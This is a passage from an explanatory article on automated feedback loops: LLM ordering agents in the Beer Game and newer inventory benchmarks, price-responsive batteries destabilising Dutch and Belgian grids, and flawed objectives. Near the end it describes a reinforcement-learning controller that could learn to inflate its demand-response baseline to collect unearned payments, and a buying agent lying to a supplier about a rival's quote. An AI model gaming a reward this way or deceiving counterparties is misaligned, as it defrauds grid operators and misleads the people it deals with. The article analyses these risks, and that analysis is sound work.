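The group's explanation is that these models have no stable ordering policy. They overreact to backlogs and neglect goods on the way, and asking them again repeats the error. This can't be the full explanation. Demand never changed, so a model that made exactly the same mistakes every time would have produced the same bad game 30 times. Some votes must have been close enough to go either way. Once two runs differ by a few cases, agents that overreact will widen the gap.

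### Training the agents

The group then retrained Qwen-3 4B with a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation. The model plays a batch of games, and the training method compares each decision with those made by the same stage in the same week of the other games. It makes a decision more likely if the weeks after it cost less than the weeks after its counterparts, and less likely if they cost more. A penalty keeps the model close to its original form. Demand in the training games was random, so the model did not practise on the step from four to eight that it later faced in the test.

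One model learned from all four stages, and separate copies of it then ran the stages, each seeing only its own stage's stock and orders. Mean cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the standard deviation fell from 26% of the mean to 13%. The worst run cost 1,353, which was still less than the best student team's cost.

In another version, each stage trained its own model only on its own costs. The average cost was higher than with the untrained model, and extreme orders still appeared late in the game.

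The group concludes that training each stage on local costs can't replace learning from the whole chain. However, the scoring scheme that worked best, and produced the reported results, also uses local costs, because it scores each decision by the later costs of the stage that made it. The group had also tried scoring decisions by the chain's total cost, which worked less well. The shared model's advantage was that it learned from the costs of all four stages. This is good evidence for training one model on records from the whole chain, and weaker evidence for making the chain's total cost each agent's objective. Either approach would require independent companies to show their cost records to their suppliers and customers, which many would refuse to do.

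### Capping what they spend

A spending cap is a hard constraint on the agent's orders that needs no training or shared data. The cap in this study limited total spending to twice total customer demand. In the 25-week game, it cut the untrained Qwen-3 4B's mean cost by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%, and reduced the standard deviation of its costs to 12% of the mean. Costs then varied about as much, relative to the mean, as after shared training, but were roughly 30% higher. Adding the cap to the trained model brought little further gain.

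In an earlier set of 20-week games, a budget limit saved GPT-5 mini 25% and Llama 4 Maverick 41%, but the small Qwen model only 3%. That 3% shouldn't be combined with the later 22%, because the longer game gave bad orders more time to compound and the models may have differed. The group calls both models Qwen-3 4B in its text, but its table for the shorter game lists an older model, Qwen2.5 3B.

The group could set its cap well because it knew what customers would buy for the whole game. A company would have to guess, and might set the cap too loose to stop much or so tight that it blocks the right response to a real surge in demand. A cap on the total also doesn't control when the agent orders, so an agent that uses most of it in the first weeks may be unable to order later.

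How much the remaining bad runs matter depends on the buyer. A retailer with 10,000 cheap items is in effect doing 10,000 runs at once, so its overall results will mostly be close to the average if the bad runs are independent. They may not be independent if copies of one model all react to the same news of a shortage. A manufacturer waiting for a single critical part has only one run, and a bad one could stop its production line. That manufacturer needs more than an agent that beats human planners on average, and 30 test runs are too few to reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand runs.

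### Goods on order and shared information

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) report in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* that LLM agents, like most of Sterman's players, give too little weight to goods already on order. They had DeepSeek and GPT models play 20-week games, 32 times for each set-up. Customer demand varied at random between 0 and 8 cases, with no trend, but the variance of orders still grew by 74% to 82% along the chain. A rule fitted to the agents' orders gave less weight to goods on order than to goods in stock in every set-up. A simple formula that followed recent demand and subtracted incoming deliveries showed no significant amplification in the same game.

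Jiang and colleagues also placed a single stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5, in a team of simpler ones. As wholesaler, distributor or factory, the stronger model cut its own stage's costs, but the whole chain cost more than one with no strong model. As retailer, it made orders somewhat steadier. Each player in the game is instructed to minimise its own cost, so the self-interest the researchers describe comes from that objective and is not a trait of the models. A company that upgrades only its own ordering agent could likewise save money while making its suppliers' orders more erratic. The extra cost disappeared once every agent could see the stock and backlogs at the other stages. Total cost was lowest when the agents shared this information and every stage had a strong model.

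*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five mostly older models, and all of them amplified swings in orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did worst, with a ratio of its order swings to those of the stage below as high as 29. Yet it was the least biased of the five on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller picks one quantity before knowing demand and then starts afresh. This suggests that performance on single orders is a poor guide to performance in a supply chain. Sharing information helped in this test too, cutting the ratios for Qwen-2.5-72B from 13.8 and 23.1 to 4.5 and 10.7. GPT-4o used the extra information to copy its partners, which brought its ratio close to zero but left it hardly exploring other strategies.

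The university group's results on information are more mixed. Telling every agent what customers had bought that week cut costs by 7% for the small Qwen model, 18% for GPT-5 mini and 25% for Llama 4 Maverick. The newer models did worse when they also received five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility, and details of stock and goods in transit often strengthened the bullwhip effect. Different demand patterns probably explain part of the disagreement with Jiang and colleagues. Their agents faced steady random demand, so stock levels elsewhere were the main thing they didn't know. In the university group's game, demand doubles without warning, so agents benefit most from knowing about that change.

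The wording of the prompt also affects costs. The group replaced the instruction to minimise total costs with a nearly identical objective, to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs. Costs fell by 44% for GPT-4o mini and 33% for GPT-4.1 mini. The group calls the effect on more advanced models negligible, but in its own figures costs rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for the small Qwen model. Anyone who edits a prompt like this should treat the edit as a change of controller and repeat the tests.

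### A failure in the connecting code

Some failures of AI supply chains have little to do with the agents. *The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2025) reported that cooperating AI agents served customers even worse than a fixed ordering rule. In its three-stage simulation, the manufacturer ordered for the whole chain and the retailer stopped ordering for itself, but the code had no step that sent goods from the manufacturer to the retailer. Stock piled up in one warehouse while the retailer ran out, and the retailer often met less than 5% of demand. It would also have run out if a human manufacturer had been bound by the same code.

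The experiment also provides little evidence about how language models behave, because in its main test of strategies an ordinary Python function stood in for the model's written answer to keep results repeatable. The fixed rule was a weak baseline, meeting only about 12% of demand. After Dhar added the missing delivery step and new stock targets, the system met all demand in the disruption he tested. The lesson for a company installing agents is that if software takes over the ordering that used to trigger a delivery, something else has to trigger it.

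### Harder tasks and newer models

The Beer Game leaves out much of what makes buying difficult. It has one product that never spoils, deliveries follow a fixed schedule, the factory can brew any amount, and customers wait for late beer instead of going elsewhere. The game is also famous, so a model's training data may include the jump in demand from four cases to eight. Relaxing just one of these conditions can change how models rank. GPT-4o had one of the lowest costs in Zhao and colleagues' Beer Game but the highest of the five models in a separate task with random delivery times.

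In a July 2026 test, *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) put single agents in charge of stock at a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks. Each agent had to infer six hidden conditions, including port congestion and a supplier's health, from noisy weekly reports, and write down each week what it thought was happening. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week.

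Two of the four models nevertheless cost more overall than a rule that orders up to a fixed target and ignores every warning sign. The models scored from −0.23 to 0.62 on a scale where that rule scores 0 and a statistical program working from the same reports scores 1. The program knew the true probabilities behind the reports and the models did not, so scores below 1 are understandable, but scores below 0 are harder to justify. Where port congestion lasted for weeks, every model ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks in which it had correctly identified a problem. The two lowest scorers ran out least often in such weeks, but they appear to have spent more on protection than it was worth.

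The most recent large test, from November 2026, includes some of the strongest models now available. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had 16 models run the buying desk of a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler, in 859 runs of 90 days each. A fixed buying rule made an average profit of $6,412. Only three models did better on average, and none did so in every run. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $7,275, Gemini 4 Carbon $7,703 and GPT-6 Astra $7,749. A script based on the practices of experienced wholesalers made $10,795.

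The Beer Game players ordered too much, but the nine models that Bansal and colleagues examined closely ordered too little, buying 5% to 42% less than the fixed rule. In the Beer Game, an unfilled order stays on record, so the agent sees the backlog grow. At the wholesaler, a shopper who finds an empty shelf leaves no record, and a restaurant that receives too little orders less in later weeks. Recorded demand then falls to match the stock, as it did for the shop that retrained its forecast on its own sales. The fixed rule corrects for sales lost to empty shelves.

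The models often identified a problem but did not act on it. In 107 of 136 cases where a model had written down its own forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven consecutive days, but it kept ordering far less than suppliers were offering and ran out on nine of the next ten days. Short deliveries drove business away in 323 runs. The agent recorded the connection in 69 of them, and it extended protection to all its customers within three days of recording it in only 12.

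Bansal and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on situations saved from earlier runs and tested it on a business it had not seen. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in twelve to one in twelve. The average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495, a difference that could be due to chance. The trained agent covered customers' orders more consistently, but it held about 0.9 days of stock when deliveries took 1.3 days on average, so it had to fill the gaps with emergency purchases at roughly two and a half times the wholesale price.

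## Electricity use that reacts automatically to prices

Electricity prices can form a feedback loop like the one between the two booksellers' programs. Those programs raised a price that nobody paid, but here each change in price switches real equipment on or off, and supply has to match demand almost exactly at every moment. Unlike a household on a fixed tariff, a battery, car charger or heat pump that follows the wholesale price reacts when it jumps, and that reaction helps to set the next price.

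A charger that responds to prices by waiting for a windy night uses power that might otherwise go to waste, and a heat pump that pauses in the early evening can avoid the need to start the grid's most expensive generators. These automatic responses cause problems when they are too large for the market or when too many devices respond at the same moment.

### The loop between price and demand

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2012), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, worked out when such a loop settles. In their model, the grid operator predicts demand for the next period, in the simplest case by assuming that it will equal demand in the period just ended. The operator schedules the cheapest generation that meets the prediction and sets the price at marginal cost, which is what one more unit would cost to produce. Customers' devices see the price and adjust their use. The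 operator then takes their actual use as its prediction for the following period, and that sets a new price. If $D(p)$ is demand at price $p$, and $S(p)$ is the amount generators would produce at that price, the whole loop is

$$S(p_{t+1}) = D(p_t)$$

so each price suits the demand of one period earlier. A high price cuts demand, the operator sees low demand and sets a low price, and the low price brings the demand back.

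Suppose every extra megawatt (MW) of demand raises the price by €0.02 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and automatic devices use 40 MW less for each €1 rise. If the price is $x_t$ above its normal level, demand falls by $40x_t$, and the next price is off by

$$x_{t+1} = -0.02 \times 40\,x_t = -0.8\,x_t$$

The loop gain is −0.8. A price disturbance of €5 becomes −€4 in the next round, then €3.20, and shrinks to about €0.50 after ten rounds. If the devices respond by 60 MW per euro, the loop gain is −1.2. The same €5 disturbance then becomes −€6, then €7.20, and reaches about €31 after ten rounds, or 50 minutes if the price changes every five minutes. A €31 deviation changes demand by almost 1,900 MW. In practice, the swings would eventually stop growing because devices can't cut more power than they are using.

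The same devices become more dangerous when supply is tight. If only a few expensive generators are left, an extra megawatt of demand might raise the price by €0.05 instead of €0.02, and then even the 40 MW response has a loop gain of −2. A fleet of devices could therefore be stable for months and then start to oscillate on a cold evening.

### Relative price elasticity

Real supply and demand curves aren't straight lines, so Roozbehani and colleagues compare elasticities. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the amount people use when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of supply is the same measure for the amount generators produce. Suppose the market in the example normally runs at €50 and 10,000 MW. A 1% price rise is €0.50, which cuts demand by 20 MW, or 0.2%, and would bring out 25 MW of extra generation, or 0.25%. Dividing the demand response by the supply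 response gives 0.8, the size of the loop gain. If customers responded by 0.3% instead, it would rise to 1.2, so even a small demand response can destabilise this market if it is larger than the supply response.

The general definition adds an exponent $l$:

$$\varepsilon_D(p,l) = \left(\frac{p}{D(p)}\right)^{l} D'(p), \qquad \theta(l) = \sup_p \left|\frac{\varepsilon_D(p,l)}{\varepsilon_S(p,l)}\right|$$

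Here $D'(p)$ is the slope of the demand curve, and $\varepsilon_S$ is the same expression for supply. With $l = 1$ the expression is ordinary elasticity, and with $l = 0$ the ratio compares slopes. The maximal relative price elasticity, $\theta(l)$, is the largest value of the ratio at any price. Roozbehani and colleagues proved that the market settles if $\theta(l)$ is below one for at least one $l \ge 0$.

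They also proved a limit on how much supply fluctuates while random shocks keep hitting demand. The average relative change from one period to the next is at most

$$\frac{C}{1-\theta}$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the shocks. At $\theta = 0.8$ the limit is $5C$, and at 0.95 it is $20C$. A market can therefore be stable on paper and still have room for very large fluctuations.

When the ratio is above one, the theorem gives no limit, but the market may still be stable. In one of the paper's examples, generating costs rise with the square of output and 0.3 units of demand do not respond to price. The ordinary ratio reaches 2 because the rest of demand is extremely sensitive to price when electricity is nearly free. With $l = 1.5$, the ratio never exceeds 0.872, which shows that the market settles. The loop gain at the price where it settles works out to about −0.86. With 0.25 units of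 unresponsive demand, the loop gain there is −1, and with less than that the market no longer settles.

A better forecast helps up to a point. If the operator in the linear example predicts demand from the average of the last two periods, a high period and a low one partly cancel, and the loop with a gain of −1.2 becomes stable. In simulations by Roozbehani and colleagues, forecasts using weighted averages of past demand could calm small disturbances in markets with ratios up to about 3, but above 1.05 some larger disturbances persisted.

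Volatility also depends on the share of demand that follows the price. In a simulated market where over 90% of demand did so, the feedback made prices 51 times as volatile. In another, where roughly 30% did, it made demand 2.3 times as volatile. These results aren't directly comparable because the two markets had different cost curves, but volatility also rose with the share of responsive demand in a further set of runs that kept the costs the same.

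### What the model leaves out

In the model, customers don't tell the operator beforehand how they will respond, and power lines and generators have no capacity limits. The model also leaves out reserves, the standby capacity that an operator can call on within minutes. On a real grid, reserves can soften the first few swings. Leaving out network limits may matter less, since Roozbehani and colleagues cite simulations in which congested lines did not change the general behaviour much.

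The model's more serious limitation is that its devices respond only to the current price, regardless of their earlier use. A real battery fills up, and a car that postponed charging still has to charge before morning. After several expensive hours, a lot of postponed demand has built up, and a small fall in price can release much of it at once. Roozbehani and colleagues expect this effect to be even stronger when devices act on price thresholds.

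They also doubt that the participants would learn to behave better. A device that can instantly change its consumption loses little from volatile prices, and a battery owner profits from them by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive.

### Bids, smoother prices and speed limits

Customers could bid, which means telling the operator in advance how much they would use at each price. Suppose 250 MW of extra demand appears in the linear example and stays. With 60 MW per euro of automatic response and no bids, the price jumps by €5 and the swings begin. With bids, the operator can solve for the price at which everything balances:

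$$p = 0.02\,(250 - 60\,p)$$

The price rises by €2.27, the devices cut their use by 136 MW, and neither oscillates. The drawback is that millions of customers or their software would have to work out their preferences and keep them up to date. A battery's bid also changes with its charge, so bids from storage would bring back some of the dynamics that bidding was meant to remove. In MIT News' *The too-smart-for-its-own-good grid*, Roozbehani said collecting information about these preferences would be difficult, though he suspected it would be worth the effort.

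He also suggested smoothing the price, so that a doubling in the wholesale market reaches customers as a slight increase. If the supplier passes on half of each change, the devices respond by 30 MW per euro of wholesale price, and the loop gain falls from −1.2 to −0.6. But the devices also respond less when the grid needs them. For the same 250 MW, the wholesale price settles €3.13 higher and the devices cut their use by only 94 MW, so generators have to cover 156 MW instead of 114 MW. Roozbehani made the same point about a sudden drop in wind, when the operator would want a strong response and might not get one.

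He also suggested updating prices every hour instead of every five minutes. In the linear example, that alone would leave the gain at −1.2 and make each round last twelve times as long. Generators would have more time to follow the swings, but the swings would still grow. Customers would also hear about a shortage up to an hour late.

Limiting how fast the devices can change their demand caps the size of the swings but doesn't stop them. If automatic demand may change by no more than 100 MW per period, a loop with a gain of −1.2 can't swing further than 50 MW either side of normal, because moving from one side to the other then takes the whole 100 MW. The limit also means that the devices need two periods instead of one to cut demand by 136 MW after a power station fails, and that a fast battery loses part of the advantage its owner paid for.

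### Why many small devices act as one large one

The 60 MW per euro in the example could come from one large battery or from 60,000 homes that each cut 1 kilowatt (kW) per euro. The loop gain is the same in both cases because the price depends only on the total. The market is stable with 40,000 such homes but becomes unstable beyond 50,000, even though the software is the same. A manufacturer that tests the software in one home will find nothing wrong, because one home moves the price by only two thousandths of a cent. A single data centre that shifted 60 MW of computing per euro would have the same effect as all 60,000 homes.

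Grids have always had millions of small loads, and because these normally run at different times, they rarely cause sudden jumps in total demand. Suppose there are 10,000 car chargers of 7 kW each. If each is on 10% of the time, independently of the others, they use 7 MW on average, and the total typically varies from that by about 0.2 MW. If they all follow the same signal, the total can jump from zero to 70 MW. The size of a synchronised jump grows in proportion to the number of devices, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

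Price thresholds make this worse. Suppose a factory setting makes all 10,000 cars charge whenever the price is below €50, and the price is €49.99. They start charging, the extra 70 MW raises the next price by €1.40 to €51.39, and they all stop. The price then returns to €49.99 and they start again, repeating the cycle for as long as they need charging. If the owners had instead set the same chargers to thresholds spread evenly between €40 and €60, each €1 rise would stop only 3.5 MW of charging, and the loop gain would be a harmless −0.07.

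Devices can also synchronise without any price. Zachary Lee and Max Zhang of Cornell University studied winter data from smart thermostats in more than 2,200 homes in New York state. Average energy use in these homes rose by 40% around 6:05 a.m., an hour before daylight (S&P Global, 2022). Zhang explained that warming the house before its owner wakes is sensible for one home, but if everyone keeps the same default, such as 6 a.m., demand on the grid spikes (Cornell University, via Nanowerk, 2022). Solar panels can't help at that hour. About 40% of US homes had smart thermostats in 2021, and Zhang expects the problem to grow as electric heating replaces gas and oil.

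These measurements from real homes show that homes with shared thermostat schedules do increase their electricity use at the same time. Use jumped once each morning and didn't swing more and more widely, because the thermostats followed the clock and didn't react to what the others had done. An operator can learn to expect a jump at 6:05, but it is much harder to prepare for one that depends on the last five minutes' price.

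### A random delay for car chargers

An obvious time for many electric cars to start charging at once is the minute a cheap night tariff begins. Under Britain's *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, home chargers also come with preset charging hours outside the peak, which the regulations define as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays. Owners can change or remove these hours, but many people leave defaults alone, and a natural default would start at 10 p.m., adding a second shared starting time.

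The same regulations address this problem by requiring the charger to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds whenever charging is about to start or its rate is about to change. The charger picks a new delay each time, to the nearest second. It must also be able to wait up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable remotely so that it can be raised later without replacing the hardware.

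If 100,000 cars begin charging at 7 kW at exactly 10 p.m., demand rises by 700 MW within seconds. If their start times are instead spread evenly over ten minutes, demand rises by 70 MW a minute, and over thirty minutes by about 23 MW a minute. Generators can follow these slower increases far more easily. With the ten-minute spread, cars start charging five minutes late on average and still have all night to finish.

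Manufacturers must include the delay as a default, but owners can cancel it. Under the regulations, it also does not apply when an equivalent random delay has already been used, or when the charger is providing certain demand-response services to the grid. The exemption for grid services makes sense because a randomly delayed response is of little use to an operator who needs help immediately.

The delay spreads out when cars start charging but doesn't reduce the number charging ten minutes later, so it does little to stabilize a price loop in which the price changes less often than that. If the price changes every half hour, all the cars have responded well before the next change, and the loop gain is the same as it would be without the delay.

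### Dutch batteries that overshoot

A loop of this kind has already disturbed the Dutch national grid. Producers, suppliers and traders submit schedules to TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid, and settle any departure from them at the imbalance price for each quarter-hour. Firms pay if they worsen the national imbalance and earn money if they reduce it. TenneT's *Electricity market* describes the result as passive balancing, in which firms watch the published prices and deliberately depart from their schedules when doing so is profitable and helps the system. TenneT sped up its publication of balance data in March 2022, according to version notes in its *Imbalance Pricing System* (2022).

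This worked well for years because TenneT had to buy less reserve power. Then batteries, solar parks and other equipment that can change output within seconds began reacting to the price too. If the grid is 300 MW short and 800 MW of batteries discharge at once, the shortage becomes a surplus of 500 MW. The price flips from high to low, and minutes later the batteries switch to charging.

Netbeheer Nederland's *Codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*, a rule change that the association of Dutch grid operators proposed to the regulator in March 2025, includes measurements from a morning when the national imbalance swung with an amplitude of 1,000 megawatts (MW) between eight and ten o'clock. Over the same two hours, meters at four large sites recorded very fast switching on and off. The operators thought weather was an unlikely cause because the switching happened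 at the same moments at all four sites. The average swing within a quarter-hour also rose from about 40 MW in late 2023 to about 60 MW in the summer of 2024. The switching at the four sites is stronger evidence than this increase, part of which may be seasonal because there is far more solar power to switch in summer than in winter.

TenneT's own reserves add to the problem. Their output can change by about 20% of their capacity per minute. If batteries turn a shortage into a surplus faster than that, the reserves TenneT called up to cover the shortage are still producing when the surplus begins. TenneT told an industry meeting in February 2025 that this makes the swings reinforce themselves. In November 2024 it had warned that the oscillations "pose a risk to the system stability of the entire continent" (Lips and Lens, 2025, *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing*).

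A few lines of code that discharge a battery above one price and charge it below another would be enough to cause this, without any advanced AI. Nobody outside the firms knows what programs they were running, and in 2025 even the industry associations said it was unclear which parties were causing the swings.

### Does older information help?

On 3 December 2024, TenneT began publishing its balance data five minutes late instead of two. It hoped that firms unsure of the current state would respond less, which would lower the loop gain. However, a controller with older information normally overshoots more. By February, TenneT had seen some improvement, though the swings were still larger than it could manage well. The weaker response seems to have reduced the swings more than the older data increased them, at least over those two winter months.

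Lips and Lens, two engineers at the University of Stuttgart, think the longer delay may backfire. They modelled a power station failure that leaves the grid 200 MW short, with two firms that can each supply 150 MW. If one responds, the shortage shrinks to 50 MW and that firm gains $g$. If both respond, they create a surplus of 100 MW and each loses $l$. If the other firm responds with probability $p$, responding earns on average

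$$(1-p)\,g - p\,l$$

and standing aside earns nothing. The two options are equally good when $p = g/(g+l)$. If both firms respond with that probability, they overshoot with probability $p^2$.

How often firms overshoot depends heavily on when they decide. Under German pricing rules, they overshoot about 15% of the time if they decide one minute after the failure and have fast equipment, and 50% of the time if they decide after ten minutes and have slower equipment. The price depends on the whole quarter-hour, and by the tenth minute the system has been short of power for most of it. Responding then is profitable for that quarter-hour even if both firms do it, so the risk of a loss deters them less. If data arrived later, more decisions could fall in those last minutes.

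Lips and Lens overstate their results when they conclude that the risk is inherent in passive balancing, because the game also has stable outcomes in which one firm always responds and the other never does. Simulated firms that learned from experience and always picked their best-scoring option nearly always reached one of these outcomes, and on average overshot in no more than 0.5% of games. Those that sometimes picked lower-scoring options overshot in 14% to 26%. Two firms might well settle into such an arrangement, but this is harder to imagine for dozens of competitors whose batteries change every month. Lips and Lens suggest giving firms a channel to coordinate.

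TenneT rejected publishing the data with no delay. It agreed that firms would then slow themselves down in time, but feared that some would deliberately push the balance the wrong way to profit from the price. It also rejected ending publication altogether, because it would then have to buy much more reserve power.

### A speed limit that nobody could enforce

Netbeheer Nederland proposed that any battery, generator or flexible load that responds to the balance data must not change its output by more than 20% of its capacity per minute, or 100 MW per minute for units above 500 MW. TenneT chose 20% to match its own reserves. A battery that now goes from zero to full power in seconds would need five minutes.

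The trade associations Energie-Nederland and Energy Storage NL accepted that the swings were a problem but opposed this limit. They argued that it would apply only to responses to the published data, which an outsider cannot distinguish from quick changes made for other reasons, such as a firm correcting its own schedule after a wind farm goes offline. They also argued that the limit would not last, because the amount represented by 20% would increase as the fleet grew.

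Their arithmetic is correct. Strategic Energy reported that TenneT expects the Netherlands to have 6.7 GW of batteries by 2030. If all of them responded together at the permitted speed, their output would change by about 1.3 GW in one minute, as much as the swings that prompted the proposal. TenneT replied that fast reserves and fast batteries cause problems only when their speeds differ, and that matching the speeds is therefore a lasting solution. Matching them should keep the reserves from lagging behind, but it doesn't prevent too many batteries from responding to the same shortage.

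The grid operators withdrew the proposal in January 2026. Netbeheer Nederland's *Intrekken codewijzigingsvoorstel operationele maximale regelsnelheid* (2026) promised a broader proposal later that year, with more attention to whether such limits can be put into practice and enforced.

### How much battery capacity is too much

Belgium uses a similar system and publishes its imbalance price every minute. Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues (2026), in *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, simulated what would have happened in 2023 if more batteries had responded to this price. Each battery discharged at full power when the latest published price was above an upper threshold, charged at full power when it was below a lower one, and otherwise did nothing. The thresholds depended on how much risk the battery's owner would accept. Every minute, the simulated grid operator activated the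 cheapest reserves to cover the remaining imbalance, which set the next price. The batteries received that price about two minutes late.

The first 200 MW of batteries cut the grid operator's balancing costs by around 12.5%. The savings shrank as more were added, and from 450 MW upwards balancing cost more than it had with no extra batteries, because the operator was paying for reserves to correct the batteries' overshoots.

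Profit per megawatt fell as more batteries joined, but it was still positive after the system as a whole had begun to lose, so battery owners had no reason to stop adding them. This is partly because the market settles on the average imbalance over each 15 minutes. If the grid is 200 MW short for half of that period and 200 MW over for the other half, the average is zero, even though the operator has to call up reserves in both directions. In the simulation, the minute-by-minute imbalances got much worse as batteries were added, while the 15-minute averages hardly moved, so anyone who monitors such a market through its settlement data will miss the problem.

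The 450 MW figure is not a forecast for Belgium, because the simulation left out the reserves that Belgium now shares with its neighbours and called up the country's own reserves once a minute instead of every four seconds. By design, the simulated batteries also did not account for their own effect on the price. A fleet with more varied or more careful software could probably grow larger before it did harm. Even in the simulation, the most cautious owners, whose batteries responded only to more extreme prices, earned more than the middle group once total capacity reached 100 MW.

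Changing the price formula helped only partly. Belgium's current formula is meant to discourage any response when the imbalance is under 25 MW, but the price can jump as soon as the imbalance leaves that band. The Belgian grid operator, Elia, acknowledged in its *Design note real time price II imbalance price formula evolutions* (2025) that the price did not accurately reflect average conditions in nearly one quarter-hour in ten in 2023. Bruninx and colleagues tested one version that smooths the jump and another that averages the prices of different reserves. The averaged price was less extreme, so it triggered fewer batteries and gave the lowest costs from 300 MW upwards. All three formulas still produced savings followed by losses.

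### Software that expects a response

Another approach is to improve the battery software's model of how the battery's actions affect the price. *Model Predictive Control-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues, 2025) combines a predictive controller with a learned one because predictive controllers alone are poor at modelling how imbalance prices form. Software that accounts for the battery's effect on the price has a reason to limit how much it trades, but it will still trade too much if it doesn't allow for ten competitors with the same software making the same calculation at the same moment.

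The grid operator can instead anticipate how firms will respond to a published price forecast, since their response changes the price. *Predicting and Publishing Accurate Imbalance Prices Using MCTS* (2024) proposes a program that tests possible forecasts on virtual batteries controlled by reinforcement learning before publishing one. Compared with Belgium's existing method, it made the published prices 20.4% more accurate under ideal conditions and 12.8% more accurate under more realistic ones. The gain depends on how closely the virtual batteries resemble the real ones, and real owners change their software without telling the grid operator.

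Sweden is considering whether to publish price data from its balancing markets. Energiforsk's *Study on publication of price information for balancing markets* (2026) weighs lower costs and more flexibility against the risk of over-reaction and network bottlenecks. Bottlenecks can occur because the imbalance price covers a whole country or region and does not reflect the capacity of local cables. A national surplus can make it profitable for every home battery in a neighbourhood to charge at once, even if the local cable is already full. CE Delft's *LS-netcongestie door kortetermijnmarktprikkels* (2025) examines this problem for Dutch households, and *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* (2025) proposes an imbalance price that takes local congestion into account. Batteries in different towns could then receive different price signals even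 if they run identical software.

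## Objectives that reward the wrong behaviour

In the Belgian simulation, battery owners kept earning money after their batteries had begun to make the grid more expensive to balance. Their software worked as intended, because its objective included only the owner's profit. Many objectives have similar faults, and the right remedy depends on whether the objective omits a cost, relies on a measure the optimiser can distort, or rewards taking money from someone else.

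### Missing costs, movable measures and other people's money

Ordering software that is scored only on storage costs can get a perfect score by ordering nothing. For a less obvious example, suppose each MWh that passes through a battery causes €30 of wear. Software scored only on trading revenue will buy a MWh at €50, sell it at €70 and record a gain of €20, while the battery's owner is €10 worse off. The owner can fix this by adding the cost of wear to the objective, if someone notices it and can estimate it. Some costs stay hidden until an emergency, as when gas sites that supplied power stations had signed up to have their own electricity cut off.

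Adding a penalty to the objective doesn't help if the optimiser can change a measurement without changing what it is meant to measure. A warehouse scored on the share of orders it ships by the promised date can raise its score by promising later dates. Similarly, a customer paid for using less electricity than usual can earn more without using less if they can raise the estimate of their usual use.

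An objective that accurately measures every cost its owner pays can also do harm, because the optimiser may improve its score at someone else's expense. A buying agent, for example, may reduce its owner's costs by lying to a supplier about a rival's quote. In electricity, suppose a company owns three 100 MW power stations that each cost €30 per MWh to run. At a price of €50 per MWh, they together earn €6,000 an hour after running costs. If shutting one down raises the price to €90, the other two earn €12,000. The company has no reason to correct this objective, and a better model of the market would only make its software more effective at raising the price.

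### Payments for electricity nobody saved

Demand-response schemes pay customers to use less electricity when supply is short. A meter can't record electricity that a site didn't use, so the schemes estimate how much the site would have used, often by averaging its use at the same hour over the previous ten days. They then pay for the difference between this baseline and the site's actual use.

Suppose a site uses 1 MW more than it needs during that hour on each of the ten days. The extra electricity costs €500 at €50 per MWh and raises the baseline by 1 MW. When the grid operator then offers €1,000 per MWh for a reduction, the site returns to its normal use for an hour and collects €1,000. It makes a €500 profit without using less than it normally would, so the payment does nothing to help the grid.

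If $N$ is the number of days in the baseline, $p$ the price of electricity, $R$ the payment per MWh and $k$ the number of paid hours before the baseline is recalculated, the inflation is profitable when

$$kR > Np$$

If an inflated baseline applies to only one paid hour, the payment has to exceed €500 per MWh for the inflation to be profitable. Schemes usually leave paid days out of the baseline, because a customer who cut its use on those days would otherwise lower its own baseline. But this also lets an inflated baseline last longer. If it lasts for five paid hours, the payment only has to exceed €100 per MWh.

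A reinforcement-learning controller could learn to do this from the payments alone, without anyone intending it. Whether it does depends partly on $\gamma$, its discount factor for later rewards. With a daily $\gamma$ of 0.95, the ten days of extra use have a discounted cost of €401 and the later payment is worth €599, so the controller gains. With a $\gamma$ of 0.8, the figures are €223 and €107, so it loses. Engineers often lengthen a controller's horizon so that it can plan around a cold night or a production run, and the same change can make distorting the baseline worthwhile.

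People have exploited flawed incentives without AI. In March 2013, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved a settlement with Rumford Paper Company, whose mill in Maine normally generated much of its own electricity. While New England's grid operator was measuring its baseline, the mill ran its generator less and bought more from the grid. It then returned to normal generation and collected payments for reductions in grid use that it had not made. Rumford agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return about $2.8 million, without admitting or denying a violation.

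One protection is to announce the hour of the event only shortly beforehand. In the example, if the event could fall in any of four hours, the site would have to inflate all four at a cost of €2,000 to earn €1,000. Many schemes also adjust the baseline on the day by comparing the site's use just before the event with its use at the same time on the baseline days. If a 5 MW site had run at 6 MW all afternoon for ten days but used 5 MW before the event, the adjustment would bring its baseline back to 5 MW. A site could defeat this by raising its use just before the event, so operators limit the adjustment. California's grid operator, for example, has limited it to 20% in either direction.

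A baseline is harder to manipulate when the operator sets it using a control group of similar customers whom it did not ask to cut their use. An enrolled customer then can't raise its own baseline by using more electricity. This works for thousands of homes but not for a paper mill, which has no close equivalent. A mill could instead buy its expected electricity in advance and sell back whatever it doesn't use. To raise its baseline, it would have to buy more electricity at the market price, and it would lose money if the price fell before it sold the excess back.

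### Agents that break rules to meet a target

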